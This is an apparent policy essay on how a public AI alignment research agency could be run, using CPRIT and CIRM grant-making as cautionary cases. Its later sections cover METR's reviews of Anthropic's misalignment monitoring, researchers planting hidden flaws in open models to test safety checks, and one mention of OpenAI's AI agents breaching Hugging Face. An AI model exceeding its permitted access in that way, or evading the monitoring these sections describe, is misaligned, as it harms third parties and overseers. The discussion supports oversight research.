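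The largest grant CPRIT had ever made went to CTNeT, a network that didn't exist when the agency awarded the money. CPRIT made the award to MD Anderson in June 2010, CTNeT registered as a nonprofit in August, and CPRIT signed the contract with it in September. The auditors couldn't establish what allowed the transfer. The application had scored 4.64 on CPRIT's scale, where 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Of 44 other applications the auditors sampled, nine had better scores but received no funding.

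CPRIT was also too close to the network to supervise it. CPRIT's board chair, vice chair and executive director had interviewed and hired the network's chief operating officer, and two senior CPRIT officials sat on the network's board. CPRIT paid the network $6.8 million in advance, although the contract allowed only reimbursement. The Baylor Lariat (2013) reported that the chief operating officer had received $160,000 in bonuses.

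Most of CPRIT's grants didn't have problems like these. The auditors checked 218 of about 3,700 applications and found only four whose scores didn't match the reviewers' recommendations. But they often couldn't tell why reviewers had made a recommendation, because CPRIT hadn't kept the records. For 60 grants to recruit scientists, worth $185 million in total, the only evidence of review was a one-page summary for each.

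Overruling a low score also looks worse if the winner has political connections. The Scientist's *Texas Cancer Institute in Hot Water Again* reported concerns about awards to companies whose applications had scored poorly with reviewers and whose owner had given $35,000 to the governor and lieutenant governor since 2007. The donations may not have affected the awards, and the owner knew of no effect, but CPRIT's records were too weak to rule one out.

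#### The prosecution and the new law

In December 2013 a grand jury indicted CPRIT's former chief commercialization officer over the Peloton award. Prosecutors alleged that the officer had deceived the board by presenting the award for approval without disclosing that nobody had reviewed it. A jury acquitted the officer in November 2014.

The approval procedure made this kind of mistake easy. The executive director's recommendations took effect unless two-thirds of the board voted against them, so board members who asked no questions in effect approved every award.

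The legislature reversed this in 2013. Two-thirds of the board must now vote for an award, and a compliance officer must first confirm that it went through the required review. The board must also set priorities for its grant programs every year, according to CPRIT's *2013 Annual Report* (2013). The compliance check would almost certainly have stopped the Peloton award, which was never reviewed, because someone would have had to sign a statement that it had been.

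The freeze lasted until October 2013. It also delayed researchers who had followed every rule, including any whose applications had already scored well.

### Peloton's drug

Judged by results, the Peloton award at the center of the criminal case was one of the best CPRIT ever made. Merck bought Peloton in 2019 for $1.05 billion, with further payments due if its drugs did well. In August 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the company's main drug, belzutifan, for certain tumors in people with von Hippel-Lindau disease, a rare inherited condition, and later for some advanced kidney cancers.

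This doesn't show that CPRIT was right to skip the review. Reviewers never rejected Peloton, and they might well have approved it, since the company was building on research from UT Southwestern, a leading medical school. If they had, patients would have gotten the same drug and the agency would have avoided a scandal.

The other two awards bypassed review in a similar way. One funded a trials network that failed, and the other was an incubator grant that CPRIT had to withdraw. One success in three is a high rate for drug development, but luck could explain it. If one in 20 such awards led to an approved drug, an official who picked three at random would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^3).

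Peloton's success is also weak evidence that reviewers lack foresight, because no reviewer made a prediction about it. Predicting it would have meant looking eleven years ahead, from the award to the drug's approval. In 2010 a good reviewer could have judged whether the biology made sense and whether the chemists knew their work, but neither a reviewer nor the officials who approved the award could have known how patients would respond in a trial years later.

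CPRIT learned very little from Peloton's success because it funded the company without first having reviewers score the proposal. Texans can't check whether reviewers would have seen its promise. An agency that wants to take risks on unusual proposals can still have scientists score them, openly fund a few of the low scorers and compare the results ten years later.

### The screening dispute at CIRM

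CIRM had the opposite problem in 2025, when it introduced a screening step that applied published rules so strictly that scientists never saw most proposals in one large program.

CIRM gets more applications than 15 scientists can discuss properly. Its preclinical development program, which prepares treatments for their first human trials, asked applicants for a short form first. Staff gave each form points for matching the agency's preferences, such as treatments for diseases of the brain and nervous system or gene therapies that work inside the body. Only the top scorers could submit a full application.

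In September 2025 Jensen reported on a letter from scientists who complained that CIRM was rejecting research without considering its scientific merit. Jensen wrote in *A California Question* (2026) that several CIRM directors were sympathetic when they heard the complaints in January. According to CIRM's *Program Preferences and Guiding Principles* (2026), board members were uncomfortable that a points threshold effectively decided which proposals got a scientific review.

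The agency's own figures largely supported the complaint. Canet-Avilés and Sambrano (2026) reported in *FY26/27 Program Guiding Principles & Review Process* that staff invited 33 of 168 applicants in the first round and 23 of 126 in the second. Staff eliminated about four in five applicants before any outside scientist read their proposals. None of the 33 projects invited in the first round dealt with blood diseases, and cancer was underrepresented in both rounds. Staff also gave points for novelty, but these made little difference, since only one of the 56 invited projects met none of the three main preferences.

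CIRM had reasons for its preferences. The 2020 ballot measure made brain diseases a priority, and the agency hoped that gene therapies given inside the body would be cheaper and reach more patients. Blood diseases and cancer already had some of the largest shares of CIRM's grants. Reviewing every application would also have left reviewers less time for each.

Even so, the staff concluded that the points system wasn't sustainable. A few narrow preferences had too much effect on the outcome, and the board would have had to keep adjusting them. In March 2026 the staff asked the board to let scientists do the screening instead. The Cancer Letter's *California state-funded institute scraps selection process* reported that CIRM had dropped the policy and that cancer researchers were resubmitting their applications.

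CIRM's preferences were a less serious problem than CPRIT's shortcuts, because CIRM published its criteria in advance and funded only projects that passed scientific review. But even when everyone follows the rules, a points system that favors brain research can lead staff to discard an excellent cancer proposal unread. A board that wants more brain research can avoid this by reserving money for it or favoring it in ties.

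#### How the new screening works

Canet-Avilés and Sambrano explained the new method with an example of 75 applications, of which about 30 would go on to full review. Twenty scientists each read 15 applications, so every application gets four readers. Each reader picks a top five and ranks them. The application's score is:

score = 0.6 × (share of readers who picked it) + 0.4 × (ranking points ÷ 20)

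A first-place ranking earns five points, second place four, and so on down to one. If three of the four readers pick an application and rank it first, first and second, it gets 14 of a possible 20 ranking points and a score of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.73. The cutoff will usually fall between 0.30 and 0.35, so this application goes through easily. CIRM can break ties at random, and its president can let through a few applications that score below the cutoff.

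The formula favors broad support over strong support. An application that one reader ranks first and the other three leave out scores 0.25 and fails, while an application that two readers rank fifth scores 0.34, which may be enough. In medicine this sensibly limits the influence of one eccentric reader, but it would be riskier in a field where experts disagree about the basics.

### Judging alignment proposals

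Reviewers disagree in medicine too, but clinical trials eventually settle many of their arguments. Alignment research often has no equivalent test. Some researchers prioritize understanding what happens inside a model, while others would rather build safeguards that work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Each group can regard the other's best proposal as a distraction.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much alignment researchers disagree about proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

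| Which judgments | How often other researchers agreed |
| --- | --- |
| All judgments, before discussion | 53% |
| All judgments, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident judgments, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident judgments, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Two reviewers choosing between two proposals by coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which weakens the hope that a panel will reach the right answer if it talks for long enough. Agreement rose only among researchers who said they were strongly confident. An alignment agency could easily apply this finding by asking all reviewers how confident they are and giving less weight to low-confidence judgments.

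The 77 percent figure overstates how much the field agrees. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so the figure covers only the easy cases. A grant panel has to choose between the last proposal it can afford and the first one it can't, which usually have similar scores. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers are right, since ten people trained in the same few programs could agree on a proposal because they share a mistake.

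However, *TASTE* may underestimate how well a real panel could judge proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version calculated that the researchers reviewing the proposals had about ten minutes for each, including discussion. They also sometimes judged work outside their specialty. Misreadings caused 17 percent of the disagreements, and unfamiliarity with earlier work caused another 9 percent. More time, better-matched reviewers and a written reply from the applicant would fix many of these.

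A larger group of disagreements would be much harder to fix. In 23 percent of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would keep working on other models. In another 21 percent they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which more careful reading would not settle.

#### Using AI to review proposals

AI models were worse at this task than people. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and the others did little or no better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

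Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power each needed to reach the same result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The plausible range for the efficiency estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

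An agency could therefore ask a model whether a proposed experiment would work or whether a cheaper one would answer the same question. It shouldn't yet use the model to decide which questions to fund. The leading models also belong to the companies whose systems the grantees would study, and it would be inconsistent to exclude a company's employees from the panel but use its model to score applications.

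#### Peer review, program managers or prizes

Proposals that divide the field would struggle in ordinary peer review. Suppose only a quarter of researchers accept the assumption behind a proposal, but all of them would rank the proposal first. Under CIRM's new screening method, it needs support from at least two of its four readers. It has about a 26 percent chance of getting that support, compared with 40 percent for an average application in CIRM's example. If the assumption is correct, the panel will usually reject the work that would have shown it to be correct.

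CIRM's rule for split panels would help a proposal only if it reached the panel. An alignment agency could apply a similar rule earlier by letting each reader send one proposal straight to full review. With 20 readers, this could add up to 20 proposals, which is a lot of extra work, so the agency might limit the option to a few readers chosen at random.

Another way to fund divisive ideas is to give a program manager a budget and let that person choose the projects, roughly as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, does. A good manager can back a project that most of the field dislikes, decide within weeks, and stop paying if it fails. CIRM's applicants, by comparison, wait two to three months after external review just to get their scores.

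The danger is that one person's judgment replaces everyone else's, which went badly in Texas. CIRM once proposed a rule that would have let its president review some applications instead of the scientists, and Consumer Watchdog's *Watch the stem cell rules changes* objected that this would be a huge change. In an alignment program, a company would also have only one person to win over, so the manager would need strict conflict-of-interest rules and a fixed term. Outside scientists should still score each proposal before the manager decides, even if the manager is free to ignore the scores. Decisions would still be fast, and the scores would make it possible to check later whether the manager or the scientists were right.

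With a prize, an agency doesn't have to predict which project will succeed, because it pays only after someone has produced a result. Prizes suit problems with a clear measure of success. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in AI models, including deception, and that the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. A state could offer a prize for reducing such failures and let anyone compete.

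But a high score on a safety test doesn't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such tests as only proxies for real-world misalignment. A large prize would encourage competitors to find whatever trick raises the score. Prizes also favor teams that can pay for their own research first. If AI agents do most of that research, the winner may be whoever has the most computing power, which would probably be an AI company unless the rules excluded them.

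Most of the money should probably still go through peer review, because it produces a public record and no single person controls it. Program managers could award a smaller share, perhaps a fifth, to proposals that divide the reviewers. Prizes would be useful for a few narrow problems where the judges know the right answer in advance, such as finding a flaw that the organizers have planted in a model.

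#### Finding the reviewers

An agency doesn't need many reviewers. By CIRM's figures, 20 scientists can screen 75 applications, and 15 can sit on the panel that follows. CIRM can choose them from a pool of up to 300 people because medical research is a huge field.

Alignment is a much smaller field. MATS, a leading AI safety fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to the unsigned analysis *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* The number of mentors roughly indicates how many people have enough experience to judge a proposal. Some mentors work for AI companies, and others for nonprofits that would want the agency's grants. CIRM's rule against reviewers from its own state would also exclude much of the field, because many alignment researchers live around San Francisco. If a quarter of the mentors were free of conflicts and willing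 to serve, the agency would have about 25 reviewers and need nearly all of them in every round.

The agency could recruit some reviewers from outside the field. Statisticians can tell whether an experiment is large enough to support its conclusion. Computer security researchers know how to test a safeguard against someone trying to break it, and psychologists have long measured traits they can't observe directly. They would be less useful for deciding whether a theoretical question matters, so each panel would still need several alignment specialists.

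CIRM already has a role that would suit specialists with conflicts of interest. When a panel lacks some expertise, it can bring in a nonvoting scientist who gives an application an initial score but not a final one. Similarly, an AI company's employee could explain whether an experiment is feasible on a large model, then leave before the panel discusses funding. The employee should have no part in reviewing studies of the company's own models, because even a factual comment could lead the panel to reject a project the company doesn't want funded.

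Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to careful review. Between September 2009 and June 2012, CPRIT received about 3,700 applications and paid its reviewers about $6.7 million, or roughly $1,800 per application. An alignment agency could spend $10,000 per application and review 200 of them for $2 million. That would pay for much more than ten minutes of attention to each, though it might not attract reviewers who could earn far more at an AI company.

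The agency would also have to keep its reviewers. CPRIT lost dozens of reviewers when its leaders approved a grant without consulting them, but it could recruit replacements from thousands of cancer researchers around the country. If 15 alignment reviewers resigned over a similar decision, there might not be another 15 to replace them.

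## How industry gains influence

Companies can influence an agency even if none of their employees sit on its board or review panels. The agency might give them money, lose staff to them or favor research they can sell. CIRM and CPRIT have had trouble with all three. An alignment agency would have a further problem because AI companies control access to the systems its grantees would want to study.

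### Grants and loans to companies

By 2012, companies had received only 6 percent of CIRM's grants, according to California Stem Cell Report. That year the board approved a record $40 million for one company, StemCells, Inc., in two awards of about $20 million each.

CIRM's scientific reviewers had twice rejected one of the two applications. Robert Klein, who had left as board chair the year before, lobbied the board to fund it anyway, and the board voted 7 to 5 to do so, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Fallout From the Trounson Affair* (2014). The company's founder, the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman, had appeared in a television advertisement for Proposition 71 and helped raise millions of dollars for the campaign, which Klein ran, according to California Stem Cell Report's *California's $5.5 Billion Stem Cell Boost* (2020).

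This was the only time the board overrode its reviewers in quite this way, but it often gave rejected applicants a second chance. They could petition the board in public, and by 2012 about a third of these petitions had succeeded. The Institute of Medicine wanted staff to hear appeals in private instead. That would have made the board harder to lobby, but it would also have made it harder for outsiders to see who was asking for what.

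The board could be much less welcoming to companies without friends among its members. When an applicant from industry complained at a 2008 board meeting that a reviewer had a conflict of interest, Klein replied that the board needed to discuss the naming of laboratories and then go to lunch.

Another company, iPierian, received $3.9 million from CIRM, starting in 2010. Its major investors had given nearly $6 million to the Proposition 71 campaign, a quarter of all the money raised. The connection looks bad, but iPierian may have deserved the awards. Its investors also gave more than the company received, a far worse return than Proposition 38's sponsor can expect for the institute at UCLA.

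According to BioCentury's *CIRM*, the StemCells award that caused most of the trouble was a $19.3 million forgivable loan. A company typically repays such a loan only if its project succeeds, which gives the lender a financial interest in the company. That creates a conflict of interest when the company applies for more money. If an alignment agency lent to an AI developer, it would profit when the developer's models sold well, even while its other grantees were looking for reasons not to release those models.

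### Staff who move between agency and grantee

Alan Trounson was CIRM's president when its board made the StemCells awards. He stepped down in April 2014 and stayed on as an adviser until June 30. On July 7, StemCells, Inc. (2014) announced in a press release that Trounson had joined its board of directors, and CIRM learned of the appointment from that release.

Within two days, CIRM banned its employees and board members from discussing StemCells with Trounson and ordered a full review of its dealings with the company (California Stem Cell Report, 2014). Later that month, CIRM said a "severely" limited investigation had found no evidence that Trounson tried to influence the agency on the company's behalf during the previous month. In February 2015, the state's political ethics agency told Trounson it had insufficient evidence of a legal violation.

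The company paid Trounson $443,500, partly in stock options, for roughly two years as a director. When asked about this, he replied that he didn't see what the conflict of interest was and that independent legal advice had cleared him, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Alan Trounson, Former CEO of California Stem Cell Agency, Later Received $443,500* (2016).

Nobody has shown that the prospect of a board seat affected anything Trounson did at CIRM, and a stem cell company has obvious reasons to want a famous stem cell scientist. But CIRM's finding covered only one month, when Trounson was already leaving. The board had approved the money two years earlier, while he was running the agency. A ban on conversations after an official leaves also does nothing about favors the official may have done earlier in the hope of a job.

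CIRM's next president, Randy Mills, promised not to work for any recipient of CIRM's money for at least a year after leaving. He put "voluntary conflict of interest restrictions" on the agenda of the July board meeting (Mills, *President's Report* slides, 2014). California Stem Cell Report's *California Stem Cell Agency and the Revolving Door* (2014) argued that the agency needed more than one person's pledge.

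People also moved in the other direction. In 2009 Ted Love, a CIRM board member with deep connections in the biomedical industry, served as the agency's interim chief scientific officer and helped design a $225 million grant program. The job would have given him access to trade secrets in companies' applications. When questioned, CIRM described Love as only a part-time adviser, but three years later the board formally praised his work as chief scientific officer. At CPRIT, two officials sat on the board of the clinical trials network their agency was funding.

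An alignment agency should expect more of this movement between agency and industry. AI companies would want to hire someone who has spent three years deciding which alignment projects to fund, and they could pay far more than the state. Most people qualified for the agency job would have worked at or applied to one of these companies, or have close friends there.

### Pressure to show commercial results

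In 2012, with $856 million left to commit, CIRM adopted a plan to move from basic research and new buildings towards clinical work. The Institute of Medicine supported this and wanted more people from industry on CIRM's board and advisory groups. The reasons, according to Lab Manager's *Independent Review Commends CIRM's Achievements, but Calls on Institute to Revise Governance*, were that companies know how to develop and manufacture a product and get it approved, and that they would have to make the large investments new therapies need.

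The Institute asked for more industry representation despite its strong concern about conflicts of interest. CIRM's law already kept executives of stem cell companies off the board, so the Institute could hope to get industry's expertise without adding more grantees.

The clinical emphasis continued under Mills, who told the board in 2014 that he would judge CIRM's work by whether it would speed up treatments, make success more likely, meet an unmet medical need, and be efficient. These were sensible criteria for an agency that had promised voters cures. But a study of how cells choose their fate, which might matter in 20 years, would do poorly on speed.

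CPRIT ran a commercialization program alongside its academic grants. Its rules called for more review of companies than of professors, including checks of their business plans and intellectual property. CPRIT's leaders bypassed much of this review for the Houston incubator and for Peloton, although Peloton's later success gave the program a real achievement. Commercial deals probably encourage shortcuts, since a company can plausibly say it needs an answer before its other investors lose interest.

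#### Whether the case for industry applies to AI

Part of the Institute of Medicine's argument applies to AI. Only a developer can build a new safeguard into its own models, so alignment research that companies ignore won't protect many people. An agency would want engineers at these companies to read its grantees' work and explain which methods are too slow or expensive to use.

A public AI safety funder has good reason to talk to companies but less reason to fund them. A small biotechnology company may have no other way to pay for its first trial, but a frontier developer already has money, models and a commercial motive to make those models do what customers ask. A grant for that kind of alignment work would mostly pay for what the company would do anyway.

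Medicine also has an outside check that AI mostly lacks. Even if a biotechnology company had captured CIRM completely, it would still have had to convince the Food and Drug Administration that its treatment worked. AI companies largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, so a lenient agency would weaken one of the few outside checks on them.

Commercial pressure could distort an alignment agency's choices even if the agency never funded a company. For example, the agency might report to legislators how many of its grantees' techniques companies had adopted, which would give it a reason to favor work that companies want. Companies will readily adopt a technique that makes a model more reliable for customers. They have much less use for a test showing that the model hides its mistakes, although independent researchers are most needed for tests like that.

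### What only the companies can supply

A state grant can pay for an alignment laboratory's computers, but not for a look inside an unreleased model.

| What researchers need | What they can do with it | How a company can withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers | Test how the model behaves | Close the account, limit its use or retire the model |
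| Model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), or deep access to them | Study the model's inner workings or retrain it | Refuse, or allow only certain experiments on its own computers |
| Internal logs | See what models did in real use and which problems the monitoring missed | Share a summary or a few chosen examples |
| Permission to publish | Let other people check the work | Veto the paper or redact the evidence |
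| Computing credits | Run large experiments | Decline to renew them |

Credits are the easiest to replace, because a state can pay for computing time or build a public cluster. The rest depend on the company's consent, which it can usually withdraw.

#### METR's experience with Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked with several levels of access in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, mainly through an API. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these weren't hard enough to establish the model's limits. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this.

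In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. In that report, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

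The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a researcher with only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers could publish their conclusion, but readers can't examine the examples to judge how serious the failures were or whether another expert would interpret them differently.

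Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions, which also counts in Anthropic's favor. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may soften a draft before sending it, and the absence of redactions can't rule that out.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

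#### More access, more redactions

Anthropic then gave METR much better access. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members had company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

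METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. When the first results came out on November 5, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

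Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto but redacted a great deal later, when it had none, probably because METR's team had seen many more secrets the second time. Deep access makes full publication harder, and a better contract would only partly fix this. Anthropic also has a serious reason for secrecy, because details that speed up its competitors could make AI more dangerous.

The access was still useful. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only API access could hardly have made that judgment.

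Secret evidence hampers research more than auditing. An auditor can look at private records and report whether a company kept its promises, but scientists need to repeat each other's experiments and argue about what the results mean. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so a field that relies on private judgments can't develop good safety standards. In this METR assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Letting more people see the data would help in such cases.

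#### How easily a company could end the arrangement

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No," because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant would have to turn down an audit over much weaker connections than some of those in this field.

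METR's published disagreements are decent evidence that these ties don't determine its findings, but they don't address the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could withdraw partway through, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator that companies can remove has to consider how each finding will affect whether they invite it back.

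A state grant would remove one kind of pressure on the evaluator, since it could pay its staff even if the company disliked its findings. But it would still have nothing to evaluate if the company stopped giving it access.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside researchers also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust."

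OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' breach of Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

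OpenAI, however, said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but didn't explain publicly what the researchers had shared or with whom.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that was too strict for people whose job included helping an evaluator. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, and any company would need some limits on what employees share. The researchers also wrote that they feared the episode had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have a grievance, but their fear is reasonable. An employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to share will probably answer an evaluator's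 next question more cautiously, and the evaluator won't know what the employee left out.

#### University researchers

Professors have less access than METR and often more to lose, because a laboratory might depend on a company for credits, early access to models, student internships and sometimes a grant. Even if the company never asks for favorable results, a professor can see that a paper showing the company's safeguards fail might make the next request for access harder, while a paper on making models more efficient is unlikely to offend anyone.

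Evidence about the influence of company funding is easy to misread. Suppose 10 percent of company-funded papers reported a serious safety problem, compared with 20 percent of other papers. The money might have changed what researchers studied or how they described it, or the companies might have chosen professors who were never very interested in safety problems. Following the same laboratories before and after they received company support would help separate these explanations, just as tracking universities that gain or lose a seat on CIRM's board would help test the agency for favoritism.

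A state agency could make such studies possible by requiring each grantee to publish its company funding, its free credits and the terms of its access. The terms matter as much as the money, because a laboratory that takes no company money but lets a company approve its papers isn't doing independent research.

### Which safeguards would help

| Safeguard | Influence it reduces | What it leaves open |
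| --- | --- | --- |
| No grants or loans to frontier developers | Company awards | Developers can still support the agency's grantees |
| A cooling-off period before staff can join a developer or grantee | Jobs as a reward for favors | Officials can wait, and good candidates may not apply |
| Money reserved for research with no obvious commercial use | Pressure for commercial results | Legislators may still ask for jobs and products |
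| A legal right of access to models and records | Dependence on a company's permission | Disputes over secrets and security |
| Research on open-weight models | Dependence on a company's permission | No view of a developer's own systems |

The ban on awards should be fairly narrow. A small company that builds tools for testing other people's models could be a good grantee, and a rule against all for-profit companies would exclude it. The ban would also have to cover nonprofits that a developer controls, or the developer could apply through one.

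Mills's one-year promise would be a reasonable starting point for a cooling-off rule, if it applied to everyone who influences grants. A year is a long time in AI, so the rule might deter the best candidates unless the agency paid people to wait. Paying $200,000 each to five people who left in a year would cost $1 million, which a large agency could easily afford. Because the field is small, the agency would have to hire some former employees of AI companies without a waiting period, but they could stay out of grants that concern their old employer.

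Giving researchers access to a company's systems would take a law, since none of these rules would do it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, regulators can require the largest online platforms to give data to researchers whom the regulators have vetted. A state could give approved researchers a similar right to study a developer's models on the developer's own computers, and let a public official settle disputes about redactions. Developers would have fair objections about security and might well challenge the law in court. The Trump administration's opposition to burdensome state AI laws would be another obstacle. If a bond measure funded research without creating such a right, researchers would still need developers' permission.

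#### What open-weight models can replace

Researchers don't need permission to study an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They can trace what happens inside it, retrain it, or plant a hidden flaw and check whether a safety test finds it. They can publish everything, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment on the same model five years later, because a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

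The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. Many of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a state that refused to fund work on Chinese models would limit which of them its grantees could study.

Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones hardly matters for a two-year project on how models come to deceive people, because by the time the grant arrives, the best open model will probably be stronger than the closed models that inspired the proposal. But the lag could make a warning about a dangerous new ability come too late, because companies may already be using that ability internally. They also have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap is larger than a comparison of public models suggests.

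Models with similar test scores can behave differently. A Chinese open model might match an older Claude on mathematics and coding but have gone through quite different alignment training. If it deceives its users in some situation, researchers would have reason to check Claude for the same fault, but they would need access to Claude to do so.

Open-weight models are least useful for studying the companies that develop AI. Researchers can't use one to find out whether a developer reads its logs, how often its agents break rules while working, or what its managers do when a test goes badly. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from examples of that monitoring, which a laboratory would not have found by studying open models.

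## What the agencies produced for the money

An agency can keep companies at a distance and still waste its money. By September 2025, CIRM had committed about $4.1 billion to grants, according to Lewis. CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 116 clinical trials with more than 4,300 participants. Dividing the grant total by these counts gives about $35 million per trial and $950,000 per participant, which seems very high.

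The ratios are misleading because they count all of CIRM's spending as the cost of its trials. In *Economic Impacts of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM)*, Wei and Rose (2019) broke down the $2.67 billion CIRM had committed by the end of 2018 and the money grantees had promised to add to the same projects.

| Type of grant | From CIRM | Share of CIRM's total | Added by grantees |
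| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and other infrastructure | $524 million | 20% | $529 million |
| Basic research | $930 million | 35% | $33 million |
| Education and training | $231 million | 9% | $8 million |
| Early development of treatments | $104 million | 4% | $12 million |
| "Disease teams," which did both laboratory and clinical work | $425 million | 16% | $93 million |
| Clinical | $455 million | 17% | $323 million |

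CIRM deliberately spent 63 percent of its money on infrastructure, basic research and training. When it began, its supporters worried that federal law would keep stem cell research out of any building that had received federal money, so California needed its own laboratories. The Institute of Medicine thought it made good sense to start with buildings, people and basic science.

CIRM had funded 56 trials by October 2019, according to Allday of the San Francisco Chronicle. Dividing the whole $2.67 billion among them gives $48 million a trial. A fairer ratio uses only the clinical grants, which come to $8 million a trial, or $16 million with all the disease-team money, some of which should count as clinical. CIRM didn't pay the full cost of the trials, since grantees added 71 cents to every dollar of its clinical grants.

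The real cost of a trial isn't simply $8 million, though. A therapy that reached its first patients in 2018 may have begun with a basic research grant in 2008, in a building that CIRM helped to pay for. Leaving out those earlier costs understates what the trial cost, but charging all of them to trials ignores whatever else the buildings and basic research produced.

The crude ratio rises to $40 million a trial if we count approved awards instead of commitments. CIRM had approved $4.6 billion of awards by June 2025, half a billion more than its commitments three months later, probably because some grants shrink, end early or wait months for a contract. The ratio may soon rise again for a reason unrelated to trials, since education will take 30 percent of CIRM's research budget for 2026–27, according to *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (Lewis, 2026).

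### What the usual counts measure

Both agencies publish many other results. Most of the CPRIT figures below come from The Perryman Group's *An Economic Assessment of the Cost of Cancer in Texas* (2024), a consultancy's study for the agency. The figure for follow-on investment (money that others put in after a grant) comes from AACI, an association of American cancer centers. CIRM's latest trial count, from March 2026, is from Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy*.

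| Measure | CIRM | CPRIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | No headline figure | 968 in fiscal 2024 |
| Patents granted | No headline figure | 11 in fiscal 2024 |
| Clinical trials | 119 | 303, including other studies |
| Participants | More than 4,300 | Almost 57,500 |
| People | More than 4,600 trainees | 323 scientists recruited to Texas |
| Follow-on investment | $1.64 billion, 2015–2018 | More than $11.6 billion |
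| Jobs | 56,549 | 224,575 |

CPRIT's 968 papers show that its grantees are active, but the count gives a landmark discovery the same weight as a minor one. Researchers can split one result into several papers, and every funder that supports a paper can count it. Patent counts have a similar problem, because a university can patent an invention that nobody uses.

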